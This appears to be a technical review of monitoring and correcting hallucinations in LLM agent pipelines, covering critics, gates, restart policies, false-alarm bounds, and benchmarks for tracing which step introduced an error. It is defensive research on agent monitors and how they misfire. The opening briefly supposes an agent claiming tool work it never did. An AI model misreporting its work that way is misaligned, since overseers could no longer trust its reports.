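- If an agent invents a tool parameter, a check can block the call and ask for a parameter that appears in the task or in an earlier tool result.
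- If an agent claims to have done work that it never did, it has to make the missing tool call. A warning alone may only produce a more convincing claim.
- If an agent builds on another agent's false claim, the correction has to start where the claim came from. The analyst can repeat step 4 ten times and will get 40% whenever it reads 400 million.

Sakib and Das ran an experiment that resembles the comparison between agents. Two models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately, then revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On 98 networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five wrong answers and changed six right ones to wrong ones. Phi-3 had started with 60% of its answers right and Gemma-2 with 91%, so Gemma-2 had far fewer errors to correct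 and far more right answers to lose.

### The deadline for a response

The deadline for intervening is the first irreversible action that depends on the hallucination, however many steps the run has left. For example, once the mail agent has sent the e-mail, no response can recall it.

A gate holds a tool call until a program or person approves it. It has slightly more time to intervene than a monitor that reads completed steps, because it can act after the mail agent has requested the e-mail and before the mail server sends it. It also has access to the exact text that would go out. A false alarm does less harm at a gate than with a rollback, because a sound run still succeeds if a person releases the e-mail ten minutes later. But a gate delays every action it guards, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

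The response also has to finish before the deadline. A person who needs an hour to check the revenue can help only if the pipeline holds the e-mail for an hour.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system acts on a monitor's alarms. They studied single agents and failures of every kind. Their monitor, a "critic," is a small language model that they trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run will fail. On tasks that were not in its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it gives a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

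When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for four variants in total. The table gives success rates without intervention and with the best variant.

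| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by about 26 points. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld (p = 0.014), where the agent fails more than 90% of the time without intervention. The ALFWorld test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, and Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain more as evidence that the effect is positive than as a precise estimate of its size.

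Almost all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks where the agent would have answered correctly right away. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three interventions it returned Chinese characters. Interventions also led to more interventions until the agents ran out of steps. On HotPotQA, the share of runs in which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

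Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. They estimate that even a perfect critic, which intervened only on runs that would fail, would add just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. That approach works for tasks that are safe to repeat, such as writing a draft, but not for tasks such as e-mailing a client.

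However, the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B solved 58 on its own, and the system intervened at least three times in each of 78 tasks. The agent failed only 42 tasks on its own, so the system must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 it could solve, a false alarm rate of at least 62%. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show the false alarm rate at the one in use. But even the best of the six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9, left Qwen-3-8B three points below its success rate without intervention.

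### Calculating the net effect

Let $s$ be the share of runs that succeed without intervention. The monitor raises an alarm on a share $d$ of the runs that would fail and a share $f$ of the runs that would succeed. The response repairs a share $r$ of the failing runs it interrupts and breaks a share $b$ of the sound ones. A share $(1-s)\,d\,r$ of all runs then changes from failure to success, and a share $s\,f\,b$ changes from success to failure. The change in the success rate is

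$$\Delta=(1-s)\,d\,r-s\,f\,b$$

Suppose $d=0.7$, $r=0.3$, $f=0.15$ and $b=0.5$. For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| | $s=0.8$ | $s=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 200 | 700 |
| Of these, interrupted | 140 | 490 |
| Of these, repaired | 42 | 147 |
| Runs that would succeed | 800 | 300 |
| Of these, interrupted | 120 | 45 |
| Of these, broken | 60 | 22.5 |
| Net change | −18, or −1.8 points | +124.5, or about +12.5 points |

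With the same monitor and response, intervening helps a pipeline whose success rate without intervention is below the break-even point $s=dr/(dr+fb)$, about 0.74 here, and hurts one whose rate is above it.

The false alarm rate matters most when few runs fail. In the earlier example, where one run in ten fails, acting on AgentForesight-7B's alarms would gain about 12 successful runs per 1,000 if $r=0.3$ and $b=0.5$. Acting on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's alarms, most of which were false, would lose about 168.

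Vasudev and colleagues use the same balance with fewer terms. With $p=1-s$ for the failure rate, $R$ for the share of failing tasks that succeed once the intervention is on, and $D$ for the share of successful tasks that then fail, their formula is

$$\Delta=p\,R-(1-p)\,D$$

They call these two rates $r$ and $d$, but each already includes how often the alarm goes off, so in the notation above the rates are $R=dr$ and $D=fb$. Intervention helps if $p>D/(R+D)$. Their version is easier to measure because it needs only the results of the same tasks with and without intervention. The longer version helps identify what to fix. If $f$ is high, the pipeline needs a better monitor or a higher threshold, and if $b$ is high, it needs a gentler response. In the set of 100 tasks, 11 of the 58 successes turned into failures, so $D$ was 19%. Since $f$ was at least 62%, $b$ was between 19% and 31%.

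Chance also contributes to both rates. Picking the better of two unaided runs raises Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, so about 11% of tasks fail on the first run and succeed on the second. About as many must succeed first and then fail. The 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries in that set are therefore close to what a plain rerun might produce, unless the fixed random seeds made runs repeat exactly. MiniMax-M2.1's fall of 26 points is much too large for chance to explain.

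Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before switching it on. In their ALFWorld pilot, $p$ was 89%, $R$ about 12% and $D$ about 56%, which puts the threshold at $0.56/0.68$, or 82%. Because $p$ was above the threshold, the test predicted a gain, and the full evaluation found one. But the estimate of $D$ rests on very few runs, because the agent rarely succeeded. If each task ran three times, as in the main experiments, there were only 16 successes, 9 of which became failures with the intervention. A 95% interval for $D$ would then run from about 33% to 77%, and the threshold from about 73% to 87%, even if $R$ were known exactly. An operator can improve such a pilot by running the agent twice without the intervention, to measure how many results change by chance.

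*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a much larger gain with a monitor that raises almost no false alarms. A program uses the tool results to recompute the total an agent states, and checks that the agent made every required call. It raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs. The system then rolls a flagged run back to the last step that gathered facts and continues live from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for sampling again, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. With $f=0$, the formula gives nearly the same gain, $0.48\times0.45$, or about 22 points. The agents did best when the message named the failed check but gave no values. This kind of check requires a task where a program can compute the correct figure, such as the market share in the revenue run.

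The formula weights all failures equally, which is wrong for some pipelines. Halting has $r=0$ and $b=1$, so it can only lower the success rate, but it keeps wrong e-mails from going out. With $s=0.8$, $d=0.7$ and $f=0.15$, halting stops 140 wrong e-mails and 120 right ones per 1,000 runs. Halting is worthwhile if a wrong e-mail does more than about 86% as much harm as a right one does good.

### Waiting for the agent to recover

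An alarm can correctly flag an error and still be unnecessary. If the analyst would have checked the annual report anyway, the run belongs to the share $s$ of runs that succeed without help, so intervening cannot improve the outcome but could make the run fail.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors on their own. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories, mostly from agents that operate a computer through its screen. Two LLMs marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 errors (52%), with a rate of 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on Web tasks. In one Web task, an agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field at step 3, noticed the mistake at step 5 and resumed its search at step 8.

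When agents recovered from an error, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks. The slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. The medians exclude errors that agents never recovered from, so they don't mean that half of all errors disappear within two or three steps. Recovery rates also varied by model. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

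Partial recovery was no better than none. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It combines classifiers trained on earlier recoveries with an LLM's assessment of the task and the last few steps. Depending on the agent's model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, and about 70% of the errors it flagged as persistent did persist. A pipeline that used it to decide when to intervene would therefore leave a quarter or more of the persistent errors uncorrected.

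ReInBench didn't execute any interventions, so it can't show that waiting works better than intervening. It also covers single agents and errors of every kind, and self-recovery may be rarer for hallucinations that pass between agents. An agent that types into the wrong field can see the result on its screen, but the analyst who receives a summary with an extra zero gets no such feedback. In the revenue run, waiting two steps after the origin would leave no time to intervene before the e-mail. Waiting makes most sense when the next few actions are reversible and the agent can still reach the evidence it misread.

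### Interventions in teams of agents

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) reports the most direct test on several agents. The paper introduces a detective game, WhoDunitEnv. In one version, one agent has the culprit's description, another has the descriptions of ten suspects, and they exchange messages to identify the culprit. A monitor uses an agent's next-token probabilities to measure how uncertain it is when it names a suspect, and estimates the chance of success from that uncertainty. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system erases the conversation and restarts the game.

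Qwen-2.5-72B's win rate rose from 59.8% to 70.1% with one restart allowed and to 72.2% with two. GPT-4o gained 6.1 points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 10.6. In a second version of the game, where every agent has some of the clues about the culprit, the gains were between 4.1 and 7.0 points. Restarts also made games longer. In the first version, games took an average of 1.6 times as many turns with one restart and 1.9 times as many with two.

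Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm didn't help. Qwen-2.5-72B then won 56.6% of games, slightly fewer than without intervention, although the difference may be noise. A plausible reason is that the false information stays in the shared conversation, as the 400 million would if only the analyst were reset. Barbi and colleagues also reviewed 50 alarms in games played by Llama-3.1-70B. Before 48% of them, an agent had hallucinated and shared incorrect information. They found nothing wrong in 24%.

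The formula helps to explain why these restarts worked better than the interventions of Vasudev and colleagues. Suppose a restarted run is independent of the first attempt and has the same chance of success, $s$. Then $r=s$ and $b=1-s$, and the net effect becomes

$$\Delta=s(1-s)(d-f)$$

A full restart therefore helps whenever the monitor interrupts a larger share of failing runs than of sound ones, and the gain grows with $d-f$. With the worst monitor that Barbi and colleagues trained, Qwen-2.5-72B gained only about two points. In the other study, the agents kept their earlier context and usually read a warning, which could push them away from a correct answer.

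Agents can't restart a task from the beginning once their actions have had effects that can't be undone. Barbi and colleagues also tested GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish and must avoid using it up. The system can't return fish that the agents have already caught, so after an alarm it erases only the latest discussion and lets them talk again. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock lasted to the end in 55% of games, up from 35%. That is a difference of only four games out of 20, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. With GPT-4o, the stock always survived, and the agents' efficiency in using it rose from 69.1% to 76.0%.

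*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares cutting an agent out with giving it new instructions. Its system, HalluProp, estimates each agent's risk of hallucinating before any agent has written a message, using the agent's role, the question and the network of connections. The study used HalluProp to pick the riskiest agent in teams that answered questions on general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. Removing that agent's outgoing connections, which blocks its useful contributions as well as its errors, gave an average accuracy of 63.6%. Giving it a more cautious role prompt gave 67.6%, and was more accurate for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

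The comparison also favours new instructions because the researchers deliberately gave some agents roles with irrelevant or misleading content, so rewriting the prompt may have removed the cause of the errors. They don't report accuracy without any intervention, so the size of either gain is unknown. Since HalluProp chooses the agent before the run, the results don't show how well a new prompt works after a false claim has spread.

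### Limiting false interventions

An operator may want to limit how many sound runs a monitor can interrupt, whatever the response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this by letting evidence build up like the winnings from a series of bets. Their monitor consists of readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool reported an error". At each step $i$, $X_i$ is 1 if at least one rule applies and 0 otherwise. The evidence after step $t$ is

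$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_i}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the highest rate at which the rules should apply in a sound run, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. The system intervenes when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small probability that the operator chooses.

Suppose $p_0=0.2$ and $e^{\lambda}=6$. The evidence then triples at each step where a rule applies and halves at each step where none does. If rules apply 20% of the time, the average factor is $0.2\times3+0.8\times0.5=1$, so the expected evidence stays the same. With $\alpha=0.01$, the system intervenes once the evidence reaches 100, for example after rules apply at five steps in a row, since $3^5=243$.

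A fair bet that starts with one unit has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long it continues. The limit therefore applies to the whole run, so the risk of a false alarm doesn't add up with every step. The rules may still apply too often in some sound runs. If the share of such runs is at most $\epsilon_0$, the probability of interrupting a sound run is at most $\alpha+\epsilon_0$.

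Chen and colleagues learn both the rules and $p_0$ from past runs, which adds error to the bound. In one of their examples, this error is 0.02, so the bound is 3% for $\alpha=0.01$ and 7% for $\alpha=0.05$. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that removing a single training run would barely change the monitor's behavior. Changing the agents' model or instructions may break the first assumption.

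In a test on a single coding agent, the method halted every run that reached the threshold. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 sound ones, saving 34% of the tokens. The success rate among finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, because three sound runs were halted and halting does not repair failing ones. With only 22 sound runs, the false alarm rate of 13.6% is too uncertain to confirm or refute the bound.

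The method suits long runs with repeated symptoms, and in this test it could not intervene before step 50. In the revenue run, a rule that compares figures with their source would apply once, at step 3, and by the numbers in the example above, one triggered rule would only triple the evidence. To stop a one-off hallucination, the pipeline has to act on a single alarm, so the check that raises it must almost never flag a correct figure.

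## Locating the origin by reading a finished trajectory

When the client complains about the 40% figure, the pipeline's operator has a record of all six steps and may know the correct market share, but still has to find the summary in step 3, where the extra zero first appeared.

People can find where a failure began by reading the trajectory, but it takes a long time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues needed about 84 hours of expert work to label the 184 failures in Who&When, their benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, almost half an hour each. If an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Researchers have therefore tried having LLMs read the trajectories instead.

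### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three procedures:

- **All at once:** The LLM receives the user's request and the whole log, and names an agent and a step in a single answer.
- **Step by step:** The LLM receives step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each time, it decides whether the latest step contains a mistake, and it stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search:** The LLM reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half and repeats the procedure until one step is left.

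In the revenue run, an LLM that reads the whole trajectory at once sees both the 40 million in the annual report and the 400 million in the summary. It also sees the absurd 40% and the e-mail, which stand out more, so it may pick step 4 as the origin. An LLM that reads step by step reaches the summary right after the annual report, before it sees the 40% or the e-mail. If it misses the extra zero there, it will probably stop at step 4, one step too late. In binary search, the LLM first chooses between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6. If it chooses the second half because of the 40%, it no longer sees the annual report and can't find the error.

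The procedures also differ in cost. If all steps are equally long, a single reading of an $N$-step log costs $N$ step lengths, while a step-by-step reader that stops at step $t$ processes

$$1+2+\dots+t=\frac{t(t+1)}{2}$$

For the revenue run with a stop at step 3, both come to six. For a 100-step run with a stop at step 50, the step-by-step reader processes 1,275 step lengths instead of 100, and binary search processes fewer than 200.

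A step-by-step reader is a monitor run on a recorded trajectory. It reads only up to the step it names as the origin, so if it outperforms an LLM that reads the whole log, the advantage can't come from seeing later steps.

### The first results on Who&When

Who&When covers failures of every kind. It has 126 logs of at most ten steps each, from teams that an algorithm put together for each question. Another 58 logs, of 5 to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Their procedure did not include replaying the runs.

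The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o when it did not have the right answer to the user's question.

| | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

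The study's best-known figures are 53.5% for naming the agent, which came from reading the whole run at once, and 14.2% for naming the step, which came from reading step by step. Both are averages over the two groups of runs, with and without the right answer. On the short runs, all three procedures were worse at naming the step than a random guess.

Giving the step-by-step reader the right answer raised its step accuracy on the short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. It made no real difference on the Magentic-One runs, where the change from 8.8% to 7.0% amounts to a single run. An operator who knows that the share should have been 4% has more information to work with than one who knows only that the client is unhappy.

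Naming the agent is easier partly because some agents fail more often than others. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) points out that a method can score well at naming agents just by guessing the ones that fail most often. In Magentic-One, the agent that browses the web made decisive errors most often, and all three procedures named it most often. A tally of diagnoses over many runs may therefore be good enough for deciding which agent to improve, even when most of the diagnoses are wrong.

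An LLM that reads the whole log at once is also better at finding roughly where the error is than at finding the exact step. On the Magentic-One runs, it came within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% of cases, against 33.6% for the step-by-step reader. Zhang, Yin and colleagues combined the two methods by having the LLM name an agent from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the log.

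Newer models do much better. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) tested seven of them on the logs, again without giving them the right answer. With a single prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 named the labelled step in 46.8% of the short runs and 27.6% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 13.5% and 3.5% for GPT-4o. The prompts differ, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the models. The 14.2% therefore understates what current LLMs can do, although the newer models still name the wrong step in most runs.

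### AgentHallu, a benchmark for hallucinations

AgentHallu, by Liu and colleagues, covers only hallucinations. It has 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a hallucinated answer. The two multi-agent frameworks, Magentic-One and OWL, supplied 187 of the trajectories, so most of the evidence concerns single agents with tools.

The benchmark sorts hallucinations into five categories. The examples below are adapted to the revenue run, and the accuracy is averaged over the five proprietary models that Liu and colleagues tested.

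| Category | What it could look like in the revenue run | Trajectories | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan states a revenue figure before anyone has looked it up | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | The summary turns 40 million into 400 million | 82 | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | The analyst divides incorrectly | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | The user supplies a wrong figure and the agent accepts it | 73 | 47.9% |
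| Tool use | The mail agent fills in an invented address | 103 | 11.6% |

Ten annotators with training in AI labeled the runs. They had the correct answer, two solutions that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro had written knowing that answer, and an LLM's suggestion of the faulty step. If the suggested step only passed on an earlier error, the annotators traced it back to its source. Before settling their disagreements by discussion, they agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, on the category in 81.9% and on the step in 77.9%. The suggestions may have raised these figures, because annotators who start from the same proposal tend to agree more often. Since they still disagreed on the step in more than a fifth of cases, a reader that contradicts the label may be right.

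Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best step accuracy, 41.1%. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, only slightly more than the 8.7% from random guessing. Accuracy was also lower on longer runs. GPT-5 identified the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. The average across the three models in this comparison dropped from 29.9% to 11.4%.

These scores probably understate how often an LLM would succeed on ordinary hallucinations. Liu and colleagues had four models label every trajectory and removed those on which all four agreed, which will have included most of the easy cases. Those four models are also among the 13 tested, so the filtering removed cases they had probably got right, and comparing them with the other nine is slightly unfair to them. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, and the progress on Who&When suggests newer models would score higher.

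GPT-5 found only 4.9% of the tool-use hallucinations, fewer than random guessing would (7.2%). Unclear labels don't explain this low accuracy, because annotators agreed on the step in 85.4% of tool-use cases, more than in any other domain. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble tracking the environment's state. In one of their examples, an agent released a brake pedal at step 4 although the task did not require it, and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the run sound. No sentence in that log is false, so a reader can find the error only by knowing which calls the task needed. Only the annotators had the correct solution. An unnecessary call is a hallucination only in a loose sense, since the agent hasn't claimed anything that the evidence contradicts.

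In three of the five cases that Liu and colleagues discuss in detail, the model named a step that was too late. One agent had to find how many bronze medals Sweden won at the 1956 Summer Olympics. At step 3 it relied on a search snippet that gave the number as zero, when it was six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the answer was wrong but blamed the final step, which only stated it. In another run, the user wrongly identified a bird as a king penguin, the agent accepted this at step 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 blamed step 10. Both models mistook a carrier, in the sense used for the revenue run, for the origin.

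### Why less text can give a better answer

Liu and colleagues also used three models to compare reading a run all at once with reading it step by step. Their F1 score measures how well a model judges whether a run is hallucinated, averaged over hallucinated and sound runs. Random guessing scores 48.5.

| Model | F1: all at once → step by step | Step accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 → 68.5 | 32.7% → 42.7% | 7,426 → 25,454 |
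| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1 → 51.1 | 19.0% → 35.9% | 6,494 → 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 → 52.2 | 21.2% → 31.2% | 5,017 → 15,630 |
| Average | 58.0 → 57.3 | 24.3% → 36.6% | 6,312 → 17,514 |

Reading the log step by step improved step accuracy by about half but used almost three times as many tokens. Reading the whole log at once was about as good or slightly better for detecting whether a run contained any hallucination.

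Neither prompt tells the model that the run failed, so a model that reads the whole log must first decide whether the answer is wrong. If it decides that the run is sound, it names no step and scores zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hindsight is useless for finding the step.

The published scores imply that GPT-5, reading the whole trajectory at once, flagged about 64% of the hallucinated runs and 17% of the sound ones, while Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged 81% and 52%. Each model named the right step in about 51% of the hallucinated runs it flagged. Gemini-2.5-Pro's higher step accuracy, 41.1% against GPT-5's 32.7%, therefore comes entirely from flagging more runs, which also led it to raise three times as many false alarms.

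The same effect could explain part of the gain from step-by-step reading, because a reader that answers after every step has more chances to flag a run. If GPT-5 still named the right step in 51% of the hallucinated runs it flagged, it would only need to flag 83% of them to reach 42.7%. Its F1 would still be 68.5 if it also flagged nearly half of the sound runs. Liu and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate for step-by-step reading, so this remains possible. It can't fully explain the gain for DeepSeek-V3.1, which named the right step in only 30% of the hallucinated runs it had flagged. At that rate, it would have reached only 30% even by flagging every hallucinated run, but it reached 35.9%.

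At least one model located the error more accurately when it had less text. This may be because later steps repeat the false claim more prominently than the step that introduced it. A prefix that ends at step 3 leaves out the 40% figure, which could draw attention away from the summary. But the prompts also differ, which could explain some of the improvement. The step-by-step prompt asks whether the latest step could lead to a wrong answer, and the model considers each step separately. An experiment that isolates the value of hindsight would tell both readers that the run failed and give both the same number of calls.

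Bi and colleagues obtained a less consistent result on AgentErrata, a dataset of 303 trajectories from single agents and a team. They injected ten types of failure, such as stopping too early or repeating steps, into successful runs. The table shows step accuracy without the solution to the task. AgentScope is their own method.

| Model | All at once | Step by step | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
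| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 17.8% | 35.0% |

Reading step by step was worse than reading all at once with GPT-5.1, although by only 4 correct runs to 10. It was clearly better with the other two models.

These near-zero scores are suspiciously low and are poor evidence that LLMs can't find these failures. When GPT-4o read the whole trajectory at once, its answer was within one step of the labelled step in 4.2% of the runs and within three steps in 23.7%, so it was off by two or three steps far more often than it was right or off by one. Ordinary mistakes would cluster around the labelled step, as they do for the same procedure on Who&When. A consistent shift would produce this pattern, either because the model and the labels count steps differently or because the model names a consequence that regularly appears two or three steps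 after the labelled step.

A step-by-step reader stops at the first error it finds, so its false alarms add up as they do for a monitor. Let $q$ be the probability that the reader stops at any given step before the labelled one, and $p$ the probability that it recognises the labelled step when it gets there. If the steps are independent, it names the right step $t$ with probability

$$(1-q)^{t-1}\,p$$

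With $q=0.05$ and $p=0.8$, this is 72% for an error at step 3, 30% at step 20 and 6% at step 50. The procedure therefore suits the short runs in AgentHallu much better than long runs.

A reader can also stop too early by naming the first real error, which is often one that an agent later repaired. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed trajectories, who found 381, an average of between seven and eight per run. Of the 331 that were not the decisive error, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted until the end, and 7% remained uncorrected but had no effect.

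### Checking the log in stages

AgentScope and TRAJDEBUG both separate the search for errors from the decision about which one mattered. Their evaluations cover failures in general.

AgentScope first turns the log into a graph. Each step becomes a node with a short structured record of its purpose, its reasoning and its action, and edges show which steps depend on which. It then checks the graph against a list of conditions that a sound run should meet, which Bi and colleagues call neural invariants because an LLM decides whether each one holds. One of them is close to the definition of a hallucination. An output $n$ violates it if

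$$\text{hallucinated}(\text{output}_n,\,W_1,\dots,W_m)$$

is true, meaning that the output asserts earlier context or tool results that don't appear in any of the stretches of log $W_1,\dots,W_m$ before it. In the revenue run, the LLM would receive the summary together with the annual report and only have to answer this one question. AgentScope collects all violations, and a final LLM call picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

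On AgentErrata, AgentScope was far ahead of both simpler procedures, but that test favours it because the injected failures belong to the same ten types that AgentScope's invariants describe. A plain LLM judge with the list of types in its prompt still found no more than 3.6% of the steps, so having the list is not enough by itself.

On Who&When, which other researchers built, AgentScope's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it reached 28.6% on the short runs, compared with 16.7% for the better of the simple procedures. With GPT-5.1, it only tied with step-by-step reading at 25.4%, and it was one run behind on the Magentic-One runs. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which generally mark the first mistake. AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, which may come later in the same chain. That is a drawback for finding the origin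 of a hallucination, although Bi and colleagues say that the last stage could select the earliest failure instead. A diagnosis took from 25 seconds for a 4-step run to more than 12 minutes and 242 LLM calls for a 120-step run.

TRAJDEBUG, the method by Qi and colleagues, follows each error from its appearance to its effect on the outcome:

1. It checks each step for conflicts with the task, the earlier log or the step itself. For every conflict, it must quote both the wrong statement and the passage that contradicts it, or it drops the accusation. In the revenue run, the two quotations would be the "400 million" in step 3 and the "40 million" in step 2.
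2. It groups conflicts with the same passage into one error. If the writer also mentions the 400 million at step 5, that doesn't count as a new error.
3. It determines whether an agent later corrected the error and whether the error left a lasting effect.
4. An LLM chooses the decisive error from those that did leave one.

To keep long logs manageable, TRAJDEBUG gives the LLM the current step in full, the two steps before it in a medium-length summary and everything earlier in a very short one. Its third stage sorts errors into four states:

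| State | Example | Still a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, no lasting effect | The analyst notices the extra zero and uses 40 million | No |
| Corrected at great cost | The agents spend more than half of the run on the wrong figure before they correct it | Yes |
| Uncorrected, with an effect | The client receives the 40% | Yes |
| Uncorrected, no effect | The summary also misstates the number of employees, which nobody uses | No |

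If the analyst spots the extra zero and reports 4%, but the writer then types 14%, a method that stops at the first error identifies step 3. TRAJDEBUG should discard that error because an agent corrected it, and instead identify step 5, which is why the run failed. Someone who wants to know which agent misreads its sources would also want to see the error at step 3, which is on the list of errors from the first stage.

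Across seven datasets, most of which cover single agents, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1%. Its underlying model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 25.7% with a single prompt. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of the other models tested with a single prompt, averaged 31.3%. On the 184 runs of Who&When, TRAJDEBUG identified the correct step in 74, Qwen3-235B alone in 63 and Claude Opus 4.6 alone in 75. TRAJDEBUG's stages thus brought a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one. Qi and colleagues didn't test TRAJDEBUG with the stronger model, so it is unknown whether the gain from the stages would add to the gain from a stronger model.

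### Long trajectories

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies longer runs by agents that write software, operate computers or analyse scientific data. Its benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 trajectories of up to 200 steps. The failures arose naturally and are of every kind, but the benchmark isn't about teams of agents.

Its labels define error differently from the decisive error in Who&When. A step is wrong if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. In the revenue run, step 3 is wrong because the search agent had the correct figure, but the analyst's division at step 4 is not, because the analyst had no other figure. If the annual report had contained a misprint and the search agent had copied it correctly,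 step 3 would not be wrong either, even though correcting it would have saved the run. These labels are useful for finding which agent needs improving, and they are fairer to a monitor, which can't be expected to detect what only the outcome revealed.

Six leading models tried to find the first mistake in each run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Two annotators agreed with each other far better (Cohen's κ of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so inconsistent labels don't explain most of the models' errors. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled trajectories. They report that it located first mistakes better than the much larger models, including on scientific tasks, which it wasn't trained on. As with AgentForesight-7B, training on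 labelled steps seems to matter more here than model size.

The trajectories also show why it is hard to work backwards from the end. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, as the mail agent's step does in the revenue run. Errors also clustered: in software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common errors, but only 35% of them were new mistakes, and the rest followed from earlier ones. By comparison, 69% of reasoning errors were new. A reader that goes by the most visible errors will therefore mostly find the consequences of earlier mistakes.

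In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. This is a problem for post-hoc attribution, which has to identify a single step. For example, the search agent might round the revenue up, the analyst might round the market down, and the writer might change "roughly" to "at least". The client may then get a badly wrong figure that no single correction would have fixed. If the error is attributed to one of these steps, the operator may rewrite the instructions of an agent that was only partly responsible.

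### What missing logs prevent

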